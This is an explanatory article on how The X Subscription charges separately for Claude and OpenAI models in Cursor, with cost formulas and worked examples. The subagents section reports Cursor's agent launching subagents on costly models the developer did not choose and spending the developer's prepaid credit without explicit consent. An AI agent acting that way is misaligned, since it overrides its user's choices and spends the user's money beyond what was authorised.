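# Separate charges for Claude and OpenAI models in Cursor under The X Subscription

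## What are Cursor, SpaceXSI and The X Subscription?

The X Subscription is a plan that SpaceXSI, SpaceX's artificial intelligence unit, launched on 12 October 2026. It includes a weekly allowance of the company's own Grok models for use in the Cursor code editor. Subscribers who use Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor pay for them separately, starting with the first request.

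Cursor is a code editor, a program in which software developers type, search and correct source code. It is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, with AI models added. When the company launched its assistant in 2023, the models mostly completed what the developer had begun to type. Today the main attraction is the coding agent. The developer describes a job in ordinary language, such as fixing a login page that rejects valid passwords, and the agent finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The agent can run on the developer's own machine or on a remote server, where it keeps working after the developer has closed the laptop.

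### Why an editor pays for every request

At each step, Cursor's agent sends a request to a large language model in a data center, and the model's maker measures that request in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Cursor's beginners' lesson *Tokens & Pricing* gives the examples of "hello", which may be one token, and "understanding", which a model may split into "under", "stand" and "ing". Models split code the same way. The software engineer Addy Osmani estimates that a variable name like getUserById takes three or four tokens, and that an agent that reads 50 files and writes a large piece of software can use millions in one session.

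Model makers sell developers access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The API list price is the public price per million tokens that a maker charges anyone who calls its model directly. Input and output tokens are priced separately. Input tokens are everything the developer's software sends to the model, including the earlier conversation, which it has to resend with each new request. Output tokens are everything the model writes back, and they cost more. *Model pricing*, a guide from the software consultancy Software Mansion, also lists a charge for storing input in a cache and a much lower charge for reading it from there later.

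Suppose an agent sends 2 million input tokens over an afternoon and gets back 100,000 output tokens, using a model that costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Without a cache, the input costs $8 and the output $2, for a total of $10. Now suppose that 1.8 million of the input tokens are repeats, which the model's maker reads from its cache at $0.40 per million, and that the other 200,000 cost $5 per million because the maker stores them for reuse. The input then costs $1.72, and the total falls to $3.72. All four rates are for one model in Cursor's current price list, but real sessions vary widely in length and in how much of the input repeats.

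When a developer picks Claude from Cursor's menu, Cursor acts as a reseller. It passes the request on, and somebody has to pay Anthropic for the tokens. With most software, an extra hour of use costs the seller almost nothing. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for other firms' models is betting that fees from light users will cover the cost of heavy ones, and coding agents have greatly increased how much heavy users consume.

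Cursor ran into this problem well before SpaceX bought it. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company dropped a plan in the summer of 2025 that had cut users off after 500 requests, and many people who were used to the cut-off ran up substantial bills. Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July. Willison took the episode as a sign that investors might soon stop subsidizing tokens. The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote that Cursor could sell more without becoming proportionally more efficient, because the extra usage kept going through expensive third-party APIs. A company that runs its own model still has to pay for chips and electricity, but it doesn't pay another company's prices for the model.

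### A menu of models

Developers can buy access to models directly from their makers, so the main reason to go through a reseller is convenience. Anthropic builds its coding agent, Claude Code, around Claude, and OpenAI builds Codex around its GPT models. Cursor let developers choose Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini or one of Cursor's own models for each task, all in one editor and on one bill. A developer could use an expensive model for a difficult design problem, then switch to a cheaper one to rename variables. If one model failed to find a bug, another might succeed. When a maker released a better model, developers could select it in Cursor without learning a new program or opening another account. Businesses could also limit sensitive code to providers that their compliance staff had approved.

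The prices alone give a developer good reason to switch. In Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, the company's current documentation, input for third-party models ranges from $0.10 to $8 per million tokens, an eighty-fold spread. Output costs five or six times as much as input for every model on that list. (The beginners' lesson still gives a typical ratio of two to four.)

Cursor also had its own models before the sale, called Composer. The documentation now groups Composer 2.5 with Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as "Cursor models", and lists Claude, GPT and Gemini as "third-party models". The practical difference for developers is in the billing, and it results from who owns the editor.

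### How Cursor and xAI came under SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and models, in 2023. xAI acquired the social network X in 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), so it already owned Grok and X when it turned to Cursor.

In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor agreed to train models together, and SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor outright. SpaceX announced on 16 June that it was exercising the option in an all-stock deal worth $60 billion, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor confirmed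 the completion in its own statement.

SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules (Fortune, 2026). Musk's AI business had until then found few corporate customers, as Advisor Perspectives noted, and programming is a lucrative market for AI. Cursor gained computing power. It said in its statement that access to SpaceX's processors would let it build stronger models that are cheaper to run, and pointed to Grok 4.6, released that same week, as an early result.

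Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models Cursor offered, were now direct competitors of Cursor's owner. OpenAI reacted within two weeks. Its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, gave notice that OpenAI would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

The AI unit changed its name twice during these months, so press coverage refers to the same business as xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. On 6 July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. On 4 October Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion to rename it SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connected this with US President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, but the new name was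 in use by the middle of the month, when Smith's *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (2026) gave it in full as SpaceX Super Intelligence and identified the unit as the former xAI.

### The launch of 12 October 2026

SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) announced the new plan, which combines four products that customers had been buying separately. Grok covers chat, voice, and image and video generation. Grok Bot is an assistant for office work. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, it has its own virtual computer, signs in to the customer's tools and carries out jobs the customer describes in a chat window. The third product is Cursor, and the fourth is X Premium, which gives an account on the social network a checkmark, creator tools and fewer advertisements.

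There are five tiers. The table combines the prices and usage multiples from the launch post with the feature list in Cursor's documentation.

| Tier | Price per month | Included usage | What the tier includes | Third-party models in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Daily access to Grok, a starter allowance for Cursor's agents, standard X | Not available |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | More use of Grok and Cursor, with Cursor models at fixed settings; checkmark, creator tools and fewer ads on X | Not available |
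| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | The benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+; agents on remote servers, automations, code hosting, automated code review, Grok Bot | Charged separately |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Everything in Premium, with priority access to models at peak times | Charged separately |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Everything in Super, with the earliest access to new products and models | Charged separately |

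Some of the names are easy to confuse. The new Premium tier is different from X Premium, the older subscription to the social network. Cursor also already had a plan called Ultra, also at $200 a month.

The "included usage" in the table is the weekly pool, an allowance for Cursor models that all the products on a subscription share. Generating images in the Grok app leaves less for the coding agent, and vice versa. The pool refreshes every week, so one day of heavy use does not use up a month's allowance. Models draw on the pool at different rates.

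The higher tiers nominally cost less for the same amount of usage. An allowance the size of the Plus plan's costs $8 on Plus, $7.50 on Premium, about $6.67 on Super and $4 on Ultra. Customers who pay for a year in advance get twelve months for the price of ten on every paid tier. The allowances are given only as multiples of a base amount, which neither the launch post nor Cursor's documentation states in tokens or dollars, so a developer cannot work out beforehand how many hours of agent work a tier will cover.

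Plus is limited for programmers. It includes Cursor's agent, but the faster mode is switched off, the model's effort is fixed at medium, and Grok 4.7's context window is capped at 256,000 tokens. Plus subscribers cannot buy access to Claude or GPT in Cursor. Using third-party models in Cursor under the new plan requires Premium, which costs $30 a month, plus a separate charge for the models themselves.

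Businesses can buy Premium, Super and Ultra for their staff at the same prices per person. SpaceXSI says this costs less per seat than the older Cursor team plans and includes three times more coding usage. Large companies can negotiate a contract with a single usage pool that all their employees share across Grok and Cursor.

### The $90 comparison

SpaceXSI's main sales argument is that the Premium tier offers, for $30 a month, the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which previously cost $90 together. That total fits earlier reports. Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* reported that X raised the price of Premium+ to $40 a month when it released Grok 3. Cursor Pro cost $20, which leaves $30 for SuperGrok.

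Any savings depend on what the customer was paying for before. Someone who held all three subscriptions saves $60 a month. A developer who wanted only Cursor and paid $20 for Pro would pay $10 more for Premium, and would also get a chatbot and a social media package.

The comparison also leaves out a difference in allowances for Claude and GPT. Cursor Pro has one monthly allowance for Cursor models and another for other companies' models, but Premium has no equivalent of the second. SpaceXSI's promise of at least twice as much coding usage as the comparable Cursor plan applies to usage "with our models". This may well be a good offer for a developer who works mainly with Grok or Composer, but one who works mainly with Claude may hardly use the allowance.

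People who already subscribe to SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium can keep their plan, with its price and features, or switch to The X Subscription and receive a refund for the unused part of the old one. SpaceXSI said it would offer the switch gradually, through each customer's billing settings, and add limited-time offers for those who switched.

According to its documentation, Cursor now sells its editor to new customers as part of The X Subscription. Existing customers can keep their plans from before the launch, which Cursor calls legacy plans. Just after the launch, Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* that the company had not made clear whether it would continue to sell Cursor separately.

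## How does the plan charge for Claude and OpenAI models?

SpaceXSI wrote in its launch post of 12 October 2026 that subscribers on Premium and above pay for third-party models through top-ups, at API list prices. Cursor's undated help pages give the details. Cursor has reworded some of these pages since the launch, so it matters which version a customer has read.

### What happens to a single request

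When a developer on Premium selects Grok or Composer in Cursor and asks the agent to fix a failing test, Cursor deducts the request from the weekly pool. The editor's settings show how much remains and when the pool next refreshes. Unused usage does not carry over to the following week, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits* (15 November 2026 version).

If the pool runs out early, the developer can wait for the refresh, move to a higher tier or pay for further use from prepaid credit. Cursor's documentation of 27 November lists this extra use of its own models at $0.50 to $6 per million input tokens and $2.50 to $18 per million output tokens. Cursor also promises never to lower the quality or speed of requests.

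If the developer picks Claude, Cursor charges every request, including the first, to prepaid credit and doesn't draw on the weekly pool. A developer with a full pool and no credit can therefore use Grok but not Claude. Credit pays for third-party models, and also for Cursor models once the pool is empty.

A May 2026 version of Cursor's *Pricing Policy* ties the rate for each model to the maker's list price, so if Anthropic changes what it charges for Claude, the price in Cursor can change too. Customers who want their data to stay in a particular region pay 10% more on eligible models.

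A single request usually costs little. Halfway through its work on the failing test, for example, the agent might send 60,000 tokens of earlier conversation that the maker reads from its cache, add 5,000 new tokens and get back 2,000. On a model that charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input, $5 for new input that it stores and $20 for output, that request would cost about 9 cents. Fixing the test with 40 such requests would use about $3.56 of credit.

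### What Free and Plus subscribers can reach

Neither Free nor Plus includes third-party models. Plus leaves out Auto, the menu option that lets Cursor choose a model for each request.

Plus subscribers also cannot use their own API keys, so those who already have an Anthropic account cannot connect it to Cursor. Among the new individual plans, Cursor's *Bring your own API key* mentions only Premium, Super and Ultra. Plus subscribers can apparently still buy credit to extend their use of Cursor models, because Cursor applies the "Premium and above" condition only to third-party models.

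On the three higher tiers, the same billing rules apply to Claude, GPT and Gemini. They may stop applying to GPT, since OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

### Top-ups and prepaid credit

A top-up is a purchase of credit, and it works much like adding money to a prepaid phone. According to Cursor's *Usage-based charges*, in its version of 18 November 2026, there are two ways to do it:

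- **Manual top-up.** The subscriber buys credit on the billing page of the Grok website whenever they choose.
- **Auto Top-up.** The subscriber sets a threshold and an amount. Whenever the balance drops below the threshold, Cursor charges the saved payment method and adds that amount. This feature is off until the subscriber turns it on.

In both cases the customer pays before using the models. The charge appears on a separate invoice from the monthly subscription fee. Unused credit carries over when the weekly pool refreshes. Cursor says it "currently" expires 365 days after purchase, so that period could change.

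Cursor instead bills subscribers on legacy plans afterwards for any extra usage they allow. In the summer of 2026, a Pro subscriber who had used up a month's allowance asked on Cursor's forum for a way to prepay $10 or $20 and spend no more than that, without a later invoice, which is similar to the new system (*Is there a prepaid option for on-demand usage*).

With Auto Top-up off, the balance limits spending under The X Subscription. Paid usage stops once the pool and the credit are gone, so the agent may stop in the middle of a job. Turning Auto Top-up on avoids the interruption, but the balance then no longer limits spending, and the subscriber needs another safeguard.

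### The monthly limit

That safeguard is the monthly additional usage limit. A subscriber who leaves it blank has no cap. The limit covers everything that credit pays for, so a developer who spends heavily on Grok after using up the weekly pool has less of the month's limit left for Claude.

The limit counts the paid usage that a customer consumes, according to the 22 November 2026 version of Cursor's *Spend limits*. Buying credit does not count toward the limit or raise it, so the limit is not a cap on card payments.

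For example, a developer starts the month with $45 of credit and a monthly limit of $40, and has set Auto Top-up to add $50 whenever the balance falls below $10. After $36 of Claude usage, the balance is $9, so Cursor charges the card $50, which is more than the monthly limit, and the balance rises to $59. The developer uses another $4 and reaches the limit. Paid usage pauses until the next month, or until the developer raises the limit, with $55 of credit unused.

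The weekly pool keeps working after a subscriber reaches the limit, so the developer in this example could carry on with Grok or Composer.

Usage can briefly exceed the limit before Cursor registers that the customer has reached it. An agent that sends many requests in quick succession could presumably exceed it by more than a person typing questions. For legacy plans, Cursor says it temporarily credits the excess and may bill some or all of it if the customer raises the limit in the same billing cycle. It describes no such credit for The X Subscription. A subscriber with a strict budget is probably safer keeping a small balance with Auto Top-up off than relying on the limit alone.

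### Subagents can use models the developer did not pick

So far, the developer has chosen the model. But Cursor's agent can also start subagents without asking the developer. Subagents are helper agents that take on part of a job and return a result. For example, an agent repairing a login page might send one subagent to search the code and another to test the page in a browser.

The choice in the model menu applies only to the main agent. Cursor's *Subagents*, in its version of 30 November 2026, gives three ways in which a subagent can end up on a different model:

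- The two built-in subagents, Explore for searching code and Browser for operating a web browser, select their own model.
- A subagent that the developer has defined in a file can have a particular model written into that file. Without one, it uses the main agent's model.
- The main agent can name a model when it starts a subagent.

Cursor charges each request at the list price of the model that ran. If a subagent runs Claude, the charge comes out of prepaid credit, even if the menu shows Grok, Composer or Auto. A developer who picked Grok to stay within the weekly pool may still end up paying for Claude.

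The charges can be significant because subagents often make most of the model calls. In the summer of 2026, Steve_C complained on Cursor's forum, in *Auto using API credits*, that Cursor kept switching to separately priced models although the chat was on Auto. A staff member traced one turn and found that the main agent had made 3 model calls on Auto, while a subagent running Claude Sonnet 5 Thinking had made roughly 45. The allowance on Steve_C's legacy Ultra plan covered all of those calls, but under the new plan's rules, the calls to Claude would have used prepaid credit.

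Running subagents in parallel uses more tokens because each one gathers its own context. Cursor estimates that five subagents working at once use about five times as many tokens as a single agent.

Cursor's staff have given inconsistent answers about whether subagents should use models other than the one the customer selected. In *Sub agents triggers even when disabled and uses Opus for no reason*, devjunaid had selected Grok 4.5, and staff replied that the agent picks a model for each subtask by design. But in *Agent launches expensive Task subagents / high-tier models without explicit user consent*, staff told another customer that subagents on that customer's plan should run on the session's model. They said the unrequested use of Opus and Sonnet, two Claude models, was a known issue that the company was working on.

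The setting for the Explore subagent's model does not affect the general-purpose subagents that the main agent starts. In *Grok 4.5 using wrong subagent model (GPT-5.6-Terra-Medium instead of Composer 2.5)*, a customer had set Explore to Composer 2.5 but found a subagent using a GPT model. Staff explained that Grok, the main agent's model, had selected the GPT model from those the customer had left enabled.

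The most direct remedy is to switch off expensive models in Cursor's settings so that the main agent cannot choose them. Developers can also set their subagents to inherit the main agent's model, but that saves nothing if the main agent is running Claude. In *Subagent Allowed Models*, staff suggested workarounds of this kind and warned that one was not a complete guarantee. The customer replied that a chat on Claude Sonnet 5 had started about six more subagents on the same model, even though the Explore setting was Grok 4.5.

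On The X Subscription, a subagent has no balance to spend if the subscriber holds no credit and leaves Auto Top-up off. Subagents should not spend a Plus subscriber's balance either, because Cursor substitutes a compatible model when a subagent's model is not part of the plan. Other subscribers can check afterwards which model ran, either on the card Cursor displays for each subagent's task or in the matching row of the usage dashboard.

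### Auto and Cursor Router

Auto is for developers who don't want to choose a model every time. It has three modes (Cost, Balance and Intelligence), and their billing differs.

Cost mode is the older version of Auto and the only version available on individual plans. Cursor treats every Cost mode request as a request to one of its own models and deducts it from the weekly pool, so the subscriber pays nothing extra if a third-party model answers. The subscriber cannot choose Claude in this mode because Cursor selects the model.

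Balance and Intelligence are available on Teams and Enterprise plans that have Cursor Router switched on. In August 2026, Cursor said that Router uses a classifier, a trained model, to sort requests by type and complexity. Router then sends simple requests to fast, efficient models and difficult ones to the most capable models.

In these two modes, the charge depends on which model handles the request. A team member might select Auto for two requests. Router might send the first, to rename a variable, to Composer, which draws on the member's weekly pool. It might send the second, a difficult redesign, to Claude, and Cursor would then charge the team's prepaid balance at Claude's list price.

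The team member may not know this has happened. According to the August version of the help page, Cursor hid the name of the chosen model by default and recommended leaving it hidden so that people would judge the results on their merits. Administrators could choose to show the name. They could also switch off up to two of the three modes or restrict the whole team to Auto.

The starting mode matters for the same reason. Cursor made Balance the default for new users, according to the version of 7 September. In November, Cursor explained that customers who had used Auto before Router launched start in Cost mode instead. Enterprise customers had to turn Router on themselves, at least in August.

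Cursor has changed how it bills Cost mode more than once, so older explanations of Auto are unreliable on this point. In August it charged a fixed price per million tokens, regardless of the model. In September Cursor wrote that all three modes were billed at the list price of the chosen model. By mid-November it was deducting Cost mode requests from the included pool.

### How teams pay

Each paid seat on a team has its own weekly pool, which members cannot share or transfer. The team pays for usage beyond these pools from one shared prepaid balance. According to the 15 November 2026 version of Cursor's *Team Pricing*, only administrators can buy credit for this balance or change Auto Top-up. If the balance is empty, a developer who needs Claude has to ask an administrator to add credit or go back to a Cursor model.

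Because the balance is shared, one person's agents can also spend money that others were counting on. Administrators can see each person's spending and cap the team's paid usage for the month, but Cursor's descriptions of the caps differ slightly. On 15 November it described a fixed limit for the team, plus a default limit for each member and exceptions for individuals. The help page of 22 November describes a single limit for a team on The X Subscription, either a fixed amount or an amount per seat, and mentions individual limits only for Enterprise customers. An administrator who needs to cap one heavy user should check which controls the dashboard offers.

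In an Enterprise account with pooled usage, a member's limit applies to everything that person uses, including the part that the contract already covers.

### The Cursor Token Rate

Individual subscribers pay only the list price for third-party models. Teams and Enterprise customers usually also pay the Cursor Token Rate, a fee of $0.25 per million tokens. On The X Subscription, Cursor deducts both the model's price and this fee from the team's prepaid balance.

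The fee is the same for input, output and cached tokens, so it raises costs proportionally more for work that relies on the cache. For example, if a model costs $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads and $20 per million for output, the fee more than doubles the cache-read price, to $0.45, but adds just over 1% to the output price.

The afternoon of agent work in the earlier example used 2.1 million tokens, so the fee would be about 53 cents with or without a cache. It would raise the $10 bill by around 5% and the $3.72 bill by around 14%.

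Grok, Composer and all requests in Cost mode are exempt from the fee. Cursor also exempts cheaper third-party models. On 27 October, its help page on the fee listed fifteen exempt models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5 Mini and several of Google's Gemini Flash models. By mid-November, Cursor had replaced the list with a rule. A model is now exempt if reading from its cache costs less than $0.10 per million tokens in every pricing tier.

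The new rule exempts only models with a cache price strictly under $0.10. In the price list of 27 November, four of the fourteen entries for third-party models meet that condition. Another three have a cache price of exactly $0.10, so customers pay the fee on them. If a model's maker changes its price, the model can gain or lose the exemption without any announcement from Cursor.

The fee is older than The X Subscription. Cursor (2025) announced it for Teams in August 2025, when it moved those customers to list prices, and applied it to all usage. Cursor said then that the fee paid for indexing customers' code and for running tools with its own custom models. It now says the fee covers search infrastructure, running and routing custom models, and processing costs. The fee no longer applies to Cursor models, so a team can avoid it by using the models that Cursor's owner makes.

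### Requests made with an own API key

Subscribers on Premium and above can use their own API key instead of prepaid credit. They open an account with a model's maker, copy the key into Cursor's settings and select that maker's models as usual. According to Cursor, the maker bills them directly for the tokens. On an individual plan, these requests don't use the weekly pool or prepaid credit, and the Cursor Token Rate doesn't apply. Subscribers still pay the plan's monthly fee.

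Teams and Enterprise customers pay twice for requests made through their own key, unless the model is exempt from Cursor's fee. If a team uses 10 million tokens of Claude this way, Anthropic bills it for the model and Cursor deducts $2.50 from its prepaid balance. The team therefore needs credit with Cursor even if it buys all its third-party models elsewhere.

Using a custom API key also changes what subagents cost. In *Incorrect model usage of subagents with custom API keys*, KirillSaltykov reported that an Explore setting had no effect during a session with a custom key. Staff replied that Cursor ties subagents to the main agent's model in such sessions. Subagents therefore can't switch to a more expensive model, but the developer also can't give routine searches to a cheaper one. If the main agent runs an expensive Claude model, every subagent does too, and Anthropic bills all of their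 tokens to the developer's key. Staff suggested switching the main chat to a different model before starting the subagent, or temporarily turning off the key and paying through Cursor.

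## What did these models cost in Cursor before, and what do they cost now?

Most individual Cursor plans used to include some Claude and GPT usage in the monthly fee, but The X Subscription includes none. The price per token is the same as before, because Cursor already charged the makers' list prices once a subscriber had used up the allowance. The cost of switching depends mainly on how much of the old allowance a developer was using, which could be as much as $400 a month on the old Ultra plan.

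### From 500 requests to $20 of usage

Until June 2025, Cursor's Pro plan cost $20 a month and included 500 requests. According to *Plans & Usage*, a Cursor help page from that period, each model used up a set number of them. Claude's Sonnet models counted double, so a developer who used only those had 250 requests a month. After that, the developer could continue at no extra charge in a slower queue, waiting from a few seconds to a minute or more, or choose to pay for more usage and skip the wait.

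Cursor's own costs were much less predictable. A "request" on this plan meant one instruction from the developer, and the agent might call the model many times to carry it out. As models improved, they worked longer on each instruction. In a passage Willison quoted, Cursor said the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones.

A subscriber who used all 500 requests paid Cursor 4 cents for each. Repairing the failing test described in the previous section took 40 calls to the model and cost about $3.56 at current prices. Cursor might have counted those calls as one request, or as a few, since it limited tool calls per request at the time. Willison suspected that Cursor was losing money on some of its savvier users.

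On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced the request count with a dollar allowance. Pro subscribers got at least $20 of model usage a month at API prices, according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. Cursor also removed the limit on tool calls and made Auto unlimited. A new Ultra plan offered 20 times the usage of Pro for $200.

Many subscribers assumed that "unlimited" applied to every model. In early July, Cursor (2025) apologized for communicating the change badly and offered the refunds described earlier. The replies were mostly angry. One customer had let conversations grow very long, believing that usage was unlimited, and learned of the allowance only when it was almost gone. Another had set a $2 spending limit and was shocked that four responses cost $1.50. Several objected that Cursor had changed the terms in the middle of a billing period.

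Some customers also thought the new allowance was smaller. One quoted Cursor's estimate that $20 would cover about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, 550 to Gemini or 650 to GPT-4.1. For someone who used only Sonnet, that was 10% fewer than the old 250, and the free slow requests were gone too. Developers who preferred the GPT model were probably better off.

Existing subscribers could stay on the 500-request plan, and some still have it. For everyone else, the dollar allowance was the normal way to pay for Claude in Cursor until October 2026.

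### One allowance becomes two

By February 2026, Cursor had three main individual plans, each with a guaranteed amount of usage at API prices:

| Legacy plan | Price per month | Included usage at API list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 |

The allowances come from the February version of Cursor's *Pricing*, and staff gave the same three amounts on Cursor's forum, in *New Pricing and Slow Pool*. A subscriber who used the whole Ultra allowance got $2 of usage for every dollar of the fee. Cursor also promised "bonus usage" but didn't say how much. The bonus could be large, since in July 2025 a customer complained about a banner telling Pro subscribers that they had saved $200 on model usage that month, which seemed unfair to people paying for Ultra.

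In February, this single allowance still covered every model. Auto was no longer unlimited and drew on it too, at fixed rates of $1.25 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

By July 2026, Cursor had split the allowance into two pools. The Cursor Models pool covered Grok and Composer, and the Other Models pool covered Claude, GPT, Gemini and the rest at their makers' prices. Cursor then doubled only the Cursor Models pool. In *Now Available 2x Included Usage*, staff told a customer that the whole allowance had not risen from 400 to 800, because the doubling excluded third-party models. They said the doubling was permanent and separate from a temporary 50% discount on Grok 4.5.

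The split makes it a little harder to say how much third-party usage each plan included just before The X Subscription. In the summer of 2026, a customer cited the $20, $70 and $400 figures from Cursor's pricing page. Staff replied, in *Question about First-party models pool limits*, that the Other Models pool was $20 on Pro and more on higher tiers. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, Cursor later removed the phrase "at least $20" from its documentation, on 24 August, and now lists the pool as "Included" on Pro and above. The calculations below assume that the older amounts still apply. Subscribers can check their own allowance on the Spending tab of Cursor's dashboard.

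### How Grok could use up the Claude allowance

On a legacy plan, some models can draw on both pools. In *Can I Transfer Included Usage Between Models?*, Ninh_Nguyen asked about moving unused GPT allowance to Grok. Staff replied that Grok and Composer automatically draw on whatever remains in the Other Models pool once the Cursor Models pool is empty. Claude and GPT cannot draw on the Cursor Models pool.

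Suppose a Pro subscriber has $20 in the Other Models pool and uses $15 more of Grok than the Cursor Models pool covers. That leaves only $5 for Claude. Enough Grok usage can empty both pools even if the subscriber never uses Claude.

If the subscriber has enabled on-demand usage, which is billed later, the order in which they use the models doesn't affect the total. If it is off, a subscriber who wants Claude is better off using it early in the month, before they use up the shared remainder on Grok.

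The X Subscription has no second pool, so there is nothing for Grok to spill into.

### Calculating the cost of a switch

Since the price per token has stayed the same, the cost of switching is fairly easy to calculate.

Let T be the value of the third-party usage a developer consumes in a month, at list price. Let A be the old plan's allowance for such models, and P the price of a plan. The two monthly bills are:

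- Legacy plan: P old + whatever part of T exceeds A
- The X Subscription: P new + T

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra cost of switching:

**Extra monthly cost = (P new − P old) + min(T, A)**

The term min(T, A) means the smaller of T and A. A developer who used $12 of a $20 allowance loses $12, because the other $8 went unused. A developer who used $50 loses $20, because they were already paying for the other $30.

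The formula assumes that the developer keeps using the same models for the same amount of work. It excludes taxes, bonus usage, any introductory offer and, for now, Grok usage beyond the included pool.

The table shows the result for the most likely switches. A negative number means that the developer pays less.

| Switch | Extra cost with no third-party use | Extra cost with the old allowance fully used |
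|---|---|---|
| Pro to Premium | $10 | $30 |
| Pro+ to Premium | −$30 | $40 |
| Pro+ to Super | $40 | $110 |
| Old Ultra to new Ultra | $0 | $400 |
| Old Ultra to Premium | −$170 | $230 |

Pro subscribers pay more in every case. Pro+ has no direct successor because nothing in the new plan costs $60. A Pro+ subscriber who moves down to Premium saves money if they use less than $30 of third-party models a month.

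The last row matters to people who bought Ultra mainly for its Claude allowance. Claude costs the same on Premium, Super and Ultra, so the higher tiers offer nothing extra to someone who uses only Claude. Premium is the sensible choice for anyone in that position who switches, and it costs less than the old Ultra plan as long as third-party usage stays below $170 a month.

A year of Premium paid in advance costs $300, which is $25 a month. For someone who now pays monthly for Pro, that reduces the difference in plan price from $10 to $5 a month.

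### What a session with Claude costs

To use the formula, a developer needs to estimate T. The afternoon of agent work with caching from the first section is a convenient unit (1.8 million cached input tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens).

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store tokens in the cache for five minutes, according to its general price page, which is $10 per million tokens for this model. At these prices, the afternoon costs $0.36 for cached input, $2 for new input and $4 for output, or $6.36 in total.

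| Model | New input, stored | Cached input | Output | Cost of one session | Sessions covered by $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $6.36 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.36 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $10 | $1.86 | 10.8 |

The first three columns of prices are per million tokens. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's price page gives a cache price of $0.20 and describes it as 5% of the input price, so the input price is $4. The output price is assumed from the entry in Cursor's price list that matches those figures. The Sonnet 5 prices are from *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026) by the software company eesel AI, which last checked the article on 8 September.

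The old Pro allowance covered about three of these sessions with Fable 5.2 or almost eleven with Sonnet 5. Real sessions vary, and one that uses the cache less costs considerably more.

Anthropic's price changes also affect the two kinds of plan differently. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 did, which lowers the price of the session from $7.95 to $6.36. On a legacy plan, a subscriber who stayed within the allowance would have paid the same and had more usage left. On The X Subscription, every Claude user's bill falls or rises as soon as Anthropic changes a price.

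### Three developers

The first developer is on Pro and uses Claude for two Fable 5.2 sessions a month. These cost $12.72, which the old allowance covers completely. On Premium, the same developer pays $30 for the plan and $12.72 for Claude, so the bill more than doubles, from $20 to $42.72.

The second is on the old Ultra plan and runs several agents at once, for a total of 80 Fable 5.2 sessions a month. Those sessions cost $508.80 at list price. The old plan covers $400 of that, so the bill is $308.80, including the $200 subscription. The new Ultra plan also costs $200 but lacks the $400 allowance, so the bill rises to $708.80. Moving to Premium would lower it to $538.80, but with a much smaller pool for Grok.

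The third developer is on Pro, works almost entirely with Grok and uses Fable 5.2 for one session a month. They use up the Cursor Models pool and then another $45 of Grok at Cursor's listed rates. The old allowance could also cover extra Grok usage, so the formula needs one more step here. On Pro, the Claude session and the extra Grok usage come to $51.36. The Other Models pool covers $20 of that, and the developer pays the remaining $31.36 plus the $20 fee, for a total of $51.36. On Premium, if the larger weekly pool covers all the Grok usage, the developer pays $30 plus $6.36 for Claude, for a total of $36.36, which is $15 less.

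| | Occasional Claude user | Heavy Claude user | Mostly Grok user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Pro to Premium | Old Ultra to new Ultra | Pro to Premium |
| Claude usage at list price | $12.72 | $508.80 | $6.36 |
| Grok usage beyond the old pool | $0 | $0 | $45 |
| Old monthly bill | $20.00 | $308.80 | $51.36 |
| New monthly bill | $42.72 | $708.80 | $36.36 |
| Difference | +$22.72 | +$400.00 | −$15.00 |

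With a general formula, if V is the Grok usage beyond the old pool and V′ is the part that the new pool still does not cover, the extra cost is:

**(P new − P old) + min(T + V, A) − (V − V′)**

A developer who switches from Pro to Premium breaks even at $30 of extra Grok usage a month, if the new pool covers all of it. Below that, Premium costs more, even if the developer never uses Claude. A Grok user who never used up the old pool saves nothing from a bigger one.

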